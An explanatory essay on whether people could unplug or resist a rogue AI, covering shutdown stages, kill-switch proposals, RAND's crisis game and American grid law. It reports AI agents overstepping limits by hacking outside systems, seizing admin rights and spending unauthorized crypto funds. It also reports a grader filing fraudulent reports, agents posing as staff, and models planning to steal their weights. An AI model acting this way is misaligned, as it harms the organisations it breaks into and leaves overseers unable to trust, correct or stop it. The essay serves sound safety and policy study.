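# Human resistance after an AI seizes networks and key systems

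## What does "just unplug it" assume?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and users and outside their control. People have long worried that such a system might take over the computer networks a society depends on, including those that carry telephone and internet traffic, process bank payments and control the power grid. Human resistance is whatever people could still do after that. They could try to switch the AI off, cut the electricity or the internet, run essential services by hand, send in soldiers whose equipment the AI cannot reach, refuse to work for it, or fight on as guerrillas. Most people new to the problem first suggest switching the AI off ("can't we just unplug it?"), and if that would work, the other measures would be unnecessary.

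No AI has seized a country's networks, but the discussion became more concrete in 2026, partly because of an incident in July. AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got past their intended controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By September, the American president, members of Congress and a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had all spoken publicly about ways to stop an AI.

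### What the AI would be holding

Key systems are the ones a society cannot do without for long: power, water, communications, payments, food supply, hospitals and military command. People now run the equipment in these systems through software, and an AI that had "seized" a system would control the accounts and permissions operators use to give orders. With a grid operator's permissions, it could open switches at distant substations and lock the engineers out of their own screens. With a bank's permissions, it could decide whose card works. Communications might matter most, because an AI that controlled them could read, withhold or forge messages. A police station would receive a minister's genuine orders and forged ones over the same line, and they would look the same.

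Turbines, pumps and grain silos stay where they are when their operators are locked out of the computers, and the people who work them can still do manual work and still have most of their knowledge. A technician who knows a substation may be able to throw the switch there by hand. Running a service by hand or with simple equipment when its computers are unavailable is called manual fallback.

The AI probably couldn't reach some networks. An air gap is the physical separation of a computer network from the internet and from other networks, so anyone who wants to move a file across has to carry it. Armed forces and some industrial plants keep their most sensitive machines behind air gaps. An air gap protects a network only if people are careful about what they carry across. Still, a seizure would likely be patchy, and nobody would be sure whether many of the systems had been seized.

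Writers on AI safety use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. "Just unplug it" assumes that regaining control would be easy because people could always cut the system's power.

### Weights, copies and data centres

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, computers run an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjust the weights a little after each batch. The weights can then stay fixed. To run the model, a computer loads the file into the memory of specialised chips and does a long series of multiplications with it for each request. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A "copy" can mean either a running instance or a stored set of weights from which someone could start one, and deleting one copy does not affect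 the others.

The strongest models run in data centres, buildings full of servers that can draw as much electricity as a town, or in the largest cases a city. Training a model and serving millions of customers at once require that scale, but running a single copy takes far less. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *W* × *T* arithmetic operations, where *W* is the number of weights and *T* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and writing one new token takes about 2 × *W*. Training therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing 3 × *T* tokens, or tens of trillions for a large model.

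Meta published the details of its 2024 model Llama 3.1. The largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens using over 16,000 Nvidia chips. At one byte per weight, the file takes up about 405 gigabytes and fits on a portable disk. One server with eight of the same chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the model, so the hardware that trained it could run about 2,000 copies. Developers of the leading models of 2026 mostly keep their sizes secret, and those models may well be bigger, but they also take far more hardware to train than to run, for the same reason.

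Closing the giant training sites would not by itself stop a model that already exists. But an AI reduced to a server or two would do far less work per day than one with a whole data centre, so taking hardware away from it would help even if that did not stop it completely.

### Three stages

How hard an AI is to switch off depends heavily on where it runs and what it can move in the physical world. Three stages are worth distinguishing.

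At the *confined* stage, the AI runs only on its operator's machines. It may still do a lot of harm by operating accounts on many computers elsewhere. Shutting down the operator's machines stops the AI from using those accounts, although ordinary programs it has left behind may keep running.

At the *escaped* stage, copies of the AI also run on machines the operator does not control, such as rented servers, hacked computers, or the hardware of someone who wants to host it. People now have two jobs that they could previously treat as one: containment, which means stopping the AI from spreading or acting, and eradication, which means removing every copy so that the AI does not return when systems are switched back on.

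At the *physical* stage, the AI also controls physical things such as robots, factories and weapons, so people can no longer count on being able to physically reach the hardware it runs on. At the far end of this stage, the AI would be self-sufficient, able to power, repair and replace its hardware without human labour.

NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, a report from the news agency AFP, summarises a similar distinction drawn by Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra. He considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control. Stopping everything is much harder in his two decentralised levels, where AI programs have permission to act on other software, files or machines. Abbass classifies systems by what people have allowed the AI to act on, while the three stages are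 based on where it runs. A confined AI can therefore still belong to one of his harder levels. People can then stop the AI itself easily enough but may have trouble stopping whatever it has set going. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, gave AFP the example of an AI that spreads a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). Defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device".

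### The intuition at its strongest

An AI can run only while its chips have power, and it controls whatever it has seized through machines that can also be stopped. It might argue better than any human and find software flaws faster than anyone can patch them, but neither ability would help against an open circuit breaker, which has no software to break into. People built the power stations and staff the control rooms. They also know where the large data centres are, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Computers seem to depend on people more than people depend on them, since people managed without computers until quite recently and no computer has ever run for long without people. Backup generators would delay the shutdown, but somebody has to deliver their fuel.

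President Trump gave the popular version of "just unplug it" in September 2026. Standart, a Bulgarian newspaper, reports in *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка" тайна за изкуствения интелект* that he was answering a question about whether AI could one day turn on humanity, in an interview with Bev Turner of the British channel GB News broadcast on 3 September. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes him in English: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Trump did not say what the gear was. Axios thought he was hinting at the emergency brakes that AI companies are working on, and added that no red button exists today because strong AI systems run across many computers.

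Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, holds a more careful version of this view that is harder to dismiss. In the Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes him as saying that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." When a company controls the machines, cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough. Vermeer calls doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do", but he thinks local action could have dealt with the incidents so far. His claim applies to the confined stage, and perhaps to the very beginning of the escaped one.

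Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told the BBC that most AI laboratories, including his own, already have various ways to unplug their own AI, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Kill switch» για την ΑΙ*. He asked whether the law should require a kill switch and whether a third party could verify that it works. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in mid-September.

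Other people accept that today's means of shutting off AI are inadequate and want to build better ones. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, whereas for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". He suggests chips that stop working unless they receive a regular signal from the authorities, say once a minute. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a valid licence to operate; Axios notes that countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism. In the most literal proposal, a newsletter post titled *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Ben Rosenfeld (2026) calls for mechanical circuit breakers on the power inputs. They would have no internet connection and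 would be designed to trip by themselves in an emergency, cutting power to the internet and to AI along with it.

### Five assumptions

Anyone who relies on the plug is relying on five things at once:

1. People notice in time.
2. Someone is willing to act, and entitled to.
3. People can locate the machines.
4. No copy survives elsewhere.
5. People can live without what they cut.

At the confined stage, the assumptions about location and surviving copies hold, because the operator knows where its own servers are and, by definition, no copies exist elsewhere. People still have to notice the problem, decide to unplug the servers, and put up with losing whatever the servers did for them. Vermeer's cable and Papernot's worm accurately describe different stages, which may be why experts seem to talk past one another on the subject.

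At the escaped stage all five assumptions matter, and they fail in different ways. If a copy survives, the people who cut the power have contained the AI only while the power stays off. If they cannot live without what they cut, they may shut down the right machines and still have to turn them back on within days. The assumption that someone is willing and entitled to cut the power combines two conditions, which different people may meet. A grid company could physically disconnect a data centre without having the legal right to, while the data centre's owner has the right but would lose money by doing so.

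Each improved plug relies less on one assumption and more on another. A chip that needs a constant signal would stop wherever it was when the signal ended, so nobody would have to find it, and any copy of the AI on such chips would stop too. But someone would still have to decide to withhold the signal, and copies on older chips would keep running. Rosenfeld's breakers are meant to remove the human decision, but they need a trigger that can recognise the emergency. Because they shut down the internet along with the AI, they also depend more than any other proposal on people's ability to live without it.

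Several of the people quoted above see the decision to use a kill switch, more than the engineering, as the weak point. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use one even when it is trivial to build, because shutting down a system carries competitive and operational costs. Nitzberg pointed out that people would have to judge when to shut a system down, possibly before they had all the information. Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI, tech leaders say* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told CNN that a superintelligent AI would be able to persuade the people in charge of the switch not to use it.

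### Sourbut's six properties

*Un-unpluggability*, a post by the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, describes six mechanical properties that can make a thing hard to switch off. Its subtitle, *Can't we just unplug it?*, was one of the main questions officials asked when Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office invited him to talk about AI. Most of his examples are things that resist removal without planning to. AI researchers usually answer the officials' question by arguing that a system will often have a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it will do better at its task if it keeps running. Sourbut treats motive as a separate question.

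| Property | Sourbut's comparisons | Assumption under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | flash floods, explosives mid-detonation, pandemics | people notice in time |
| Imperceptibility | coups involving treachery, latent reservoirs of disease | people notice in time |
| Robustness | the internet, military command structures, ant colonies | people can locate the machines; no copy survives |
| Dependence | large banks, energy production, telecoms | people can live without what they cut; someone is willing to act |
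| Defence | governments, militaries, dangerous animals | someone is willing to act |
| Expansionism | invasive species, computer viruses, wildfire | people can locate the machines; no copy survives |

(Sourbut did not write with the five assumptions in mind; the last column is a reading of his argument.)

Rapidity means that a system gains power too fast for people to react, even if they have all the access they need. The speed is relative to the responder, so a pandemic can count as rapid just as a flash flood does. For AI, the usual worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Sourbut sees no real remedy except to anticipate and build cautiously, and he calls quicker shutdown mechanisms for data centres "a minor palliative".

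The danger from an AI system can be imperceptible in two ways. People may not notice that the system is becoming powerful, or they may know how powerful it is but not see that it is heading toward harm, so they have no reason to switch it off. The second is a particular problem with trained neural networks, because nobody can yet determine a network's goals from its weights, and observing its behaviour cannot guarantee in general that it is safe.

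Software engineers already work to make systems robust, and they treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw. Sourbut, who has done this kind of work, says they explicitly plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of the machines. Ordinary good practice therefore makes systems harder to unplug even when no AI is plotting anything, because anyone trying to shut one down has to find and act on more points of failure. Sourbut did not know how to mitigate this.

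Dependence is the "too big to fail" problem, in which removing a system also damages the valuable things that rely on it. Sourbut adds that the people who value those things then have a reason to oppose the removal, and he asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system. Dependence therefore affects people's willingness to unplug a system as well as their ability to do without it. Papernot made the economic part of this point to AFP, saying that the more daily life runs on AI, the more legitimate functions stop when somebody cuts off the computing power.

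Sourbut's "defence" includes weapons, hacking ability, propaganda, public relations and legal protection, whether a system uses them or keeps them in reserve as a deterrent. This property fits the five assumptions least well. A deterrent makes people less willing to act, but a guard can keep them away from a machine even when they know exactly where it is. From the physical stage onwards, the assumption that "people can locate the machines" therefore has to mean that they can reach them too.

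The post singles out expansionism because it tends to produce the other properties. Exponential growth can look negligible for a while and then suddenly become large, and replication also creates spare copies. Software is easy to copy, and Sourbut notes that people are likely to do some of the copying. Licensing and monitoring computing hardware might help beforehand, but he thinks these measures are probably too late once a self-copying AI is at large. People often end up waiting for wildfires and invasive species to run out of resources, or learning to live with them.

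These properties come in degrees, and Sourbut thought enough of any one could make a system very hard to unplug. He argued that developers have a clear incentive to build in robustness, and about as much incentive to build in rapidity and dependence, at least while they compete for market share. He thought imperceptibility, defence and expansionism were more likely to come later, with systems that understand their own situation. He expected human users to be the first to resist unplugging, as much from emotional attachment to AI companions as from economic need.

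### Yudkowsky and Soares on pulling the plug

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, discuss unplugging an AI in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's AIs run in corporate data centres and that companies do not like to turn off a source of revenue. They also say companies have repeatedly observed AIs planning to steal their own weights and dismissed each case because the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. Both points go against the assumption that someone is willing to act. The second is more uncomfortable because people had noticed what the AIs were planning and still dismissed it.

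Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI smarter than its operators would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late to respond. By the time the operators noticed, its code might be running elsewhere. They name several possible refuges, which undermine different assumptions. Small, efficient copies on stolen computers would be hard to find, and some could survive if others were shut down. A data centre in a rogue state might have a known address, but nobody outside that state would have the right to turn the machines off. The AI might also find some other way to run on computers "that humanity wouldn't turn off". This is the dependence Sourbut describes, except that here the AI would seek it on purpose.

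The main difference between the two accounts is intent. Sourbut's properties can accumulate by accident, each at its own pace, and people might catch some of them early. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an adversary that knows its own weaknesses and humanity's better than people do, and plans accordingly. Such an adversary would anticipate an attempt to unplug it, and would need to break only the weakest of the five assumptions. A reader who doubts that AI systems will soon plan like this can set aside most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, except the points about revenue and dismissed warnings, which depend only on how companies behave.

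## Would people notice in time and agree to act?

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. The companies behind the agents later published some of the dates, which show how long people took to notice and what they did next. As far as anyone has reported, all of these cases were at or near the confined stage. No published evidence suggests that any agent was aiming at a key system. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test.

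### Four incidents

OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives the fullest account, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds the times that Hugging Face recorded. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers a breach of an Australian government website, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the company's own statement about three organisations that its Claude models entered during tests. The State of AI, a news site, adds that two of the three had not noticed. AndreyEx's Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) covers the latest case, from October.

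| Outside system | Began | Who noticed | How long that took | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed organisations (Anthropic's models) | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, searching its logs after 21 July | About three months or more, for the earliest | Nobody stepped in; Anthropic found it in records of past tests | Anthropic; The State of AI |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (an OpenAI agent) | 18 June, US time | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 55 days, and 29 more before OpenAI told Australia | Nobody stepped in; OpenAI found it in records of past runs | Information Age |
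| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 9 July; inside its main systems from 11 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July | Four days at most for Hugging Face, 11 for OpenAI | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July | OpenAI; Dubach |
| Epoch AI's website (agents that Trajectory Labs was testing) | 20 October | Epoch AI | The agents were still active | After a block on direct access, agents tried other routes | AndreyEx |

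Hugging Face and Epoch AI, a research organisation that produces a mathematics benchmark for AI, were the only victims known to have noticed the agents during an attack. Both attacks were conspicuous. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI recorded more than 36,000 requests to a decoy in three hours, and set up a channel for the agents to message its staff. The testers had provoked the behaviour in the Epoch AI attack by giving about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly telling them never to give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.

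In the Australian case, nobody in the country knew about the breach for twelve weeks. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it got into the government health portal between about four and five in the morning, Canberra time. OpenAI's email about the breach went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".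 The damage seems to have been small, as OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records or kept a way back in.

Harmful actions by AI agents were often disclosed long after they happened. Manifold Security, which sells protection against such agents, keeps a ledger of harmful actions that the agents' operators did not intend, and by 30 October it held 59 incidents. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). That overstates how long companies took to notice, because it includes the time they spent deciding what to publish. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Google's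 Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google confirmed it in September after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

All these figures leave out incidents that nobody has found yet, and they come from a period when almost nobody was looking. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, although its logs had contained evidence of incidents since April. It then went through 141,006 test runs in little more than a week. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that six of them had reached outside organisations.

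### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through a software store on OpenAI's network and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the store offline and tightened some controls, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the public internet again.

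OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly calls this a failure to act on them. The alert of 27 June is probably the best available evidence on whether people would agree to act, because stopping would have been so easy. The test had no customers, it ran on OpenAI's own machines, and the people looking at the alert could have recommended ending it. They apparently saw a test behaving oddly, which is common in tests of this kind.

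Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring. Those credentials could have been very useful to an AI trying to stay hidden.

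OpenAI moved fast once it understood what was happening, which is the best evidence for the other side. On 20 July it stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut their network connections. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. No published account describes the agents resisting. However, OpenAI found one more version of the model still running, which it shut down on 29 July. Even a developer searching its own computers needed nine days to find everything, so the confined stage is a little less simple than it looks.

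Switching an agent off also seems to have worked better than telling it to stop. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute last summer, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick a real person into accepting malicious software. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's review found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after someone told the model it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

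Detection may well be faster from now on. OpenAI already used an automatic review system to monitor agents in its commercial products, but not in its internal tests. When it ran the system on records of the Hugging Face attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its test and reinforcement-learning traffic. Detection is also easier when agents write out their reasoning as they work. On 26 June, for example, an agent spent funds from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Its notes, which OpenAI read in September, included the question of whether it had permission.

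This remedy's weakness is that the monitors are AI models too. When an OpenAI agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government site without permission, the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers wrong and others right. On 6 October, one of the graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found, according to Forlini. People can also read a grader's records, but they would have to suspect it first.

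### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Nobody in these incidents had to decide what a country should do. RAND has tried to find out how officials would make that decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a crisis game called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. Michael Vermeer, who said that a local cut-off means unplugging a cable, co-wrote the paper.

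Each run took two hours and had between 11 and 14 players. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet members and senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was an official.

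In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. By the second turn, set a week later, the government had established that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

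The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to deter China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first days could rule out the right response later. Fear of further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive options.

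They did find some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of military and other essential systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But in all four runs they doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which equipment was most at risk or how switching it off would affect the public, and, lacking a better list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. By the second turn they were discussing counterattacks that ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In two runs they could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines themselves.

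The players recommended that the government be able to quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI and trace an attack, probably with help from AI companies. They said essential services need backups and secure communications, and that someone should write a detailed plan, before any crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. They also wanted a private channel to China on rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would be used to it. Smith and colleagues attribute these recommendations to the players and plan to test some of them in later runs.

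The game is weak evidence about whether officials would notice a rogue AI. RAND's story began with 26 deaths and identified the culprit a week later, whereas a patient AI might avoid doing anything so conspicuous. The players also had reason to suspect AI from the start, because they knew the exercise was about it. Many of them thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, partly because the agents had already spread everywhere in the script. Nobody in a game loses money or a job by recommending a shutdown. Four runs, with small changes to the scenario between them, are also too few to show how often a real committee would choose one option over another. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people find they lack when responding, and in all four runs they lacked a list of what to switch off.

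### Reasons to hesitate

Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published a year before the Hugging Face attack, also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks disagreed about how to escalate a risk. Governments and developers had no shared view of which warning signs mattered most, and detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The study recommended agreed criteria, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and escalation procedures that companies rehearse regularly. It also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of substantial resources before anyone detected the danger. Without a threshold, on-call staff like those at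 OpenAI on 27 June have to judge each case for themselves, and they usually have a reason to carry on.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman had described those reasons soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. His Second Thoughts post, *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, treats the dismissal as a test case for shutting down an AI. The board had the power to remove its chief executive, but within days the reaction forced it to take him back. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal would have collapsed without him. Newman expects similar opposition to shutting down an AI. It would hurt particular people, such as shareholders, staff and customers, who know exactly what they are losing, while the benefit, a disaster avoided, would be spread over everyone on Earth.

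Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and would certainly prevent a disaster costing *L*, and the probability of the disaster is *p*. For society, shutting down is worthwhile once *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. A company that pays all of *C* but would bear only a fraction *s* of the loss will wait until *p* exceeds *C*/(*sL*). If the disaster would cost a thousand times as much as the shutdown, society should act at a probability of 0.1%. A company that expects to bear a hundredth of the loss would wait until the probability reached 10%, even if it was honest about the risk.

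One of Newman's readers replied in the comments that he had it backwards. The reader argued that people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it when no real reason appeared. People could switch off an AI too, the reader said, if they had an actual reason. This is a fair correction to the analogy, but the reason would still have to convince people at the time, when they stood to lose from the shutdown. Even afterwards, a shutdown that prevents a catastrophe looks much like a false alarm. Newman gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. If NASA's managers had put off the 1986 launch because of the cold, there would have been no explosion to prove them right.

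There would also be many false alarms. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. No company could halt its systems for each one. The Australian agency had a similar problem on a small scale, since the inbox that received OpenAI's warning also attracted hoaxes and staff checked it once a day. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that OpenAI had sent such warnings to more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

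Newman's prediction about money has been less accurate so far. In July OpenAI abandoned a whole family of research models, and in September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Both decisions must have been expensive. But no customer yet relied on any of those models, and Newman's argument is strongest for a system that businesses use every day. No developer has yet had to switch off such a system because it was out of control.

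He also doubted that the people in charge would know how to shut a model down. GPT-4 ran in several versions and data centres, and Microsoft ran its own copies. In 2016 Microsoft switched off Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages, then accidentally turned it back on a week later. The model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July is a more recent example. Newman proposed giving the decision to an independent group, similar to the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course. The group would have clear criteria and rehearse regularly, though he admitted the criteria would be hard to write. It would also need the legal power to order a shutdown.

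Disagreement between states would slow the response further. In the Australian case, the government could complain to Altman, but OpenAI held the agent and its records. In a larger crisis, one government might suspect that another had sent the AI, or that a rival would take advantage while other countries' systems were off. The RAND players also worried about such opportunism, and asked for ways to deter it while the United States dealt with the attack.

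Deception could make every one of these problems worse. Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure the person whose approval it needed, and some of the agents at Epoch AI posed as its staff. People caught these crude tricks, though the public didn't learn about Mythos 5's until October. An AI that had taken over communications could deceive people more effectively. It could persuade the people with authority to wait, as Hinton fears, but the RAND game suggests that rushing them could also work. The players were ready to treat a Chinese attack as an act of war, so an AI able to forge the evidence might only have to make them blame China.

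## What would cutting the power achieve?

If people noticed a rogue AI in time and agreed to cut off its electricity, American officials would have no quick legal way to do so, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). The white paper, led by Jeff Colgan, a political scientist who directs the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, covers only American law and the data centres where developers and their customers run leading American models. Colgan and his co-authors also doubt that a power cut would stop the servers, because data centres keep backup power for outages.

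### The last of six steps

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps. Cutting the grid connection comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
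| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords, voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems; a court order takes time |
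| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operators | Many private companies have to act, one missed route is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

AI agents have already caused problems at the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have used passwords and accounts unknown to their operators. In July, OpenAI still stopped its agents by removing their accounts and shutting down the models, without having to cut the power. According to Axios, the company now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would speed up those steps.

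The sixth rung matters only if the others fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's accounts and monitoring against it, or people can't agree soon enough that the AI is out of control. All four would be very unlikely to occur together if they were independent, but a capable AI could cause them all by deceiving or threatening the people in charge and feeding them false records. Colgan and colleagues therefore expect a hostile system to aim for this combination.

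### A case for the breaker

If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might quickly ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider a less extreme case, in which a moderately dangerous AI runs on identifiable hardware and its developer cannot shut it down.

In their example, a medium-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many customers' servers. The licence limits what the company may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more logins for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts money from its victims as consulting fees and adapts faster than they can respond. Meanwhile,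 it sends the company false records that show nothing wrong.

Even here, cutting the grid connection is a poor choice. The building's owner could switch off one customer's servers without affecting anyone else's, while a utility would have to disconnect every tenant, and the building would probably keep running on its generators. If the owner refused, a judge could order it to switch the servers off. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown when companies will not act voluntarily, and they call the grid "at best a weak backstop".

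Researchers have identified five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail today, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on site, and uncertainty about which institutions have the legal authority to act. Finding the machines may be harder than the size of the famous data centres suggests, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The sites that could host a rogue AI are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it.

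The law is the main obstacle to cutting the power, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The people who wrote the rules for the American grid never considered that a computer's activity in one building might endanger people thousands of miles away. Utilities generally have a duty to serve their customers, and the usual grounds for disconnection are unpaid bills or dangerous equipment. A court order might eventually allow a shutoff, but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

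The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has mostly used them to keep power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and utilities to connect their systems. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used authority meant for wars and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A power added in 2015 covers cyberattacks, but Congress wrote it to protect the grid itself, so an AI that was robbing hospitals might not qualify. A determined administration could try to stretch these laws, as the Trump administration has for coal, and defend itself in court afterwards.

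Electricity shortages have produced the nearest thing to a routine for disconnecting data centres. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that during a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators, to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning. From June 2027, PJM, which operates the grid for nearly 70 million people between Virginia and Illinois, planned to cut off data centres of 50 megawatts or more during shortages, with payment and usually at least 30 minutes' warning, according to Scott in *The Grid Just Told Data Centers It Might Pull the Plug*.

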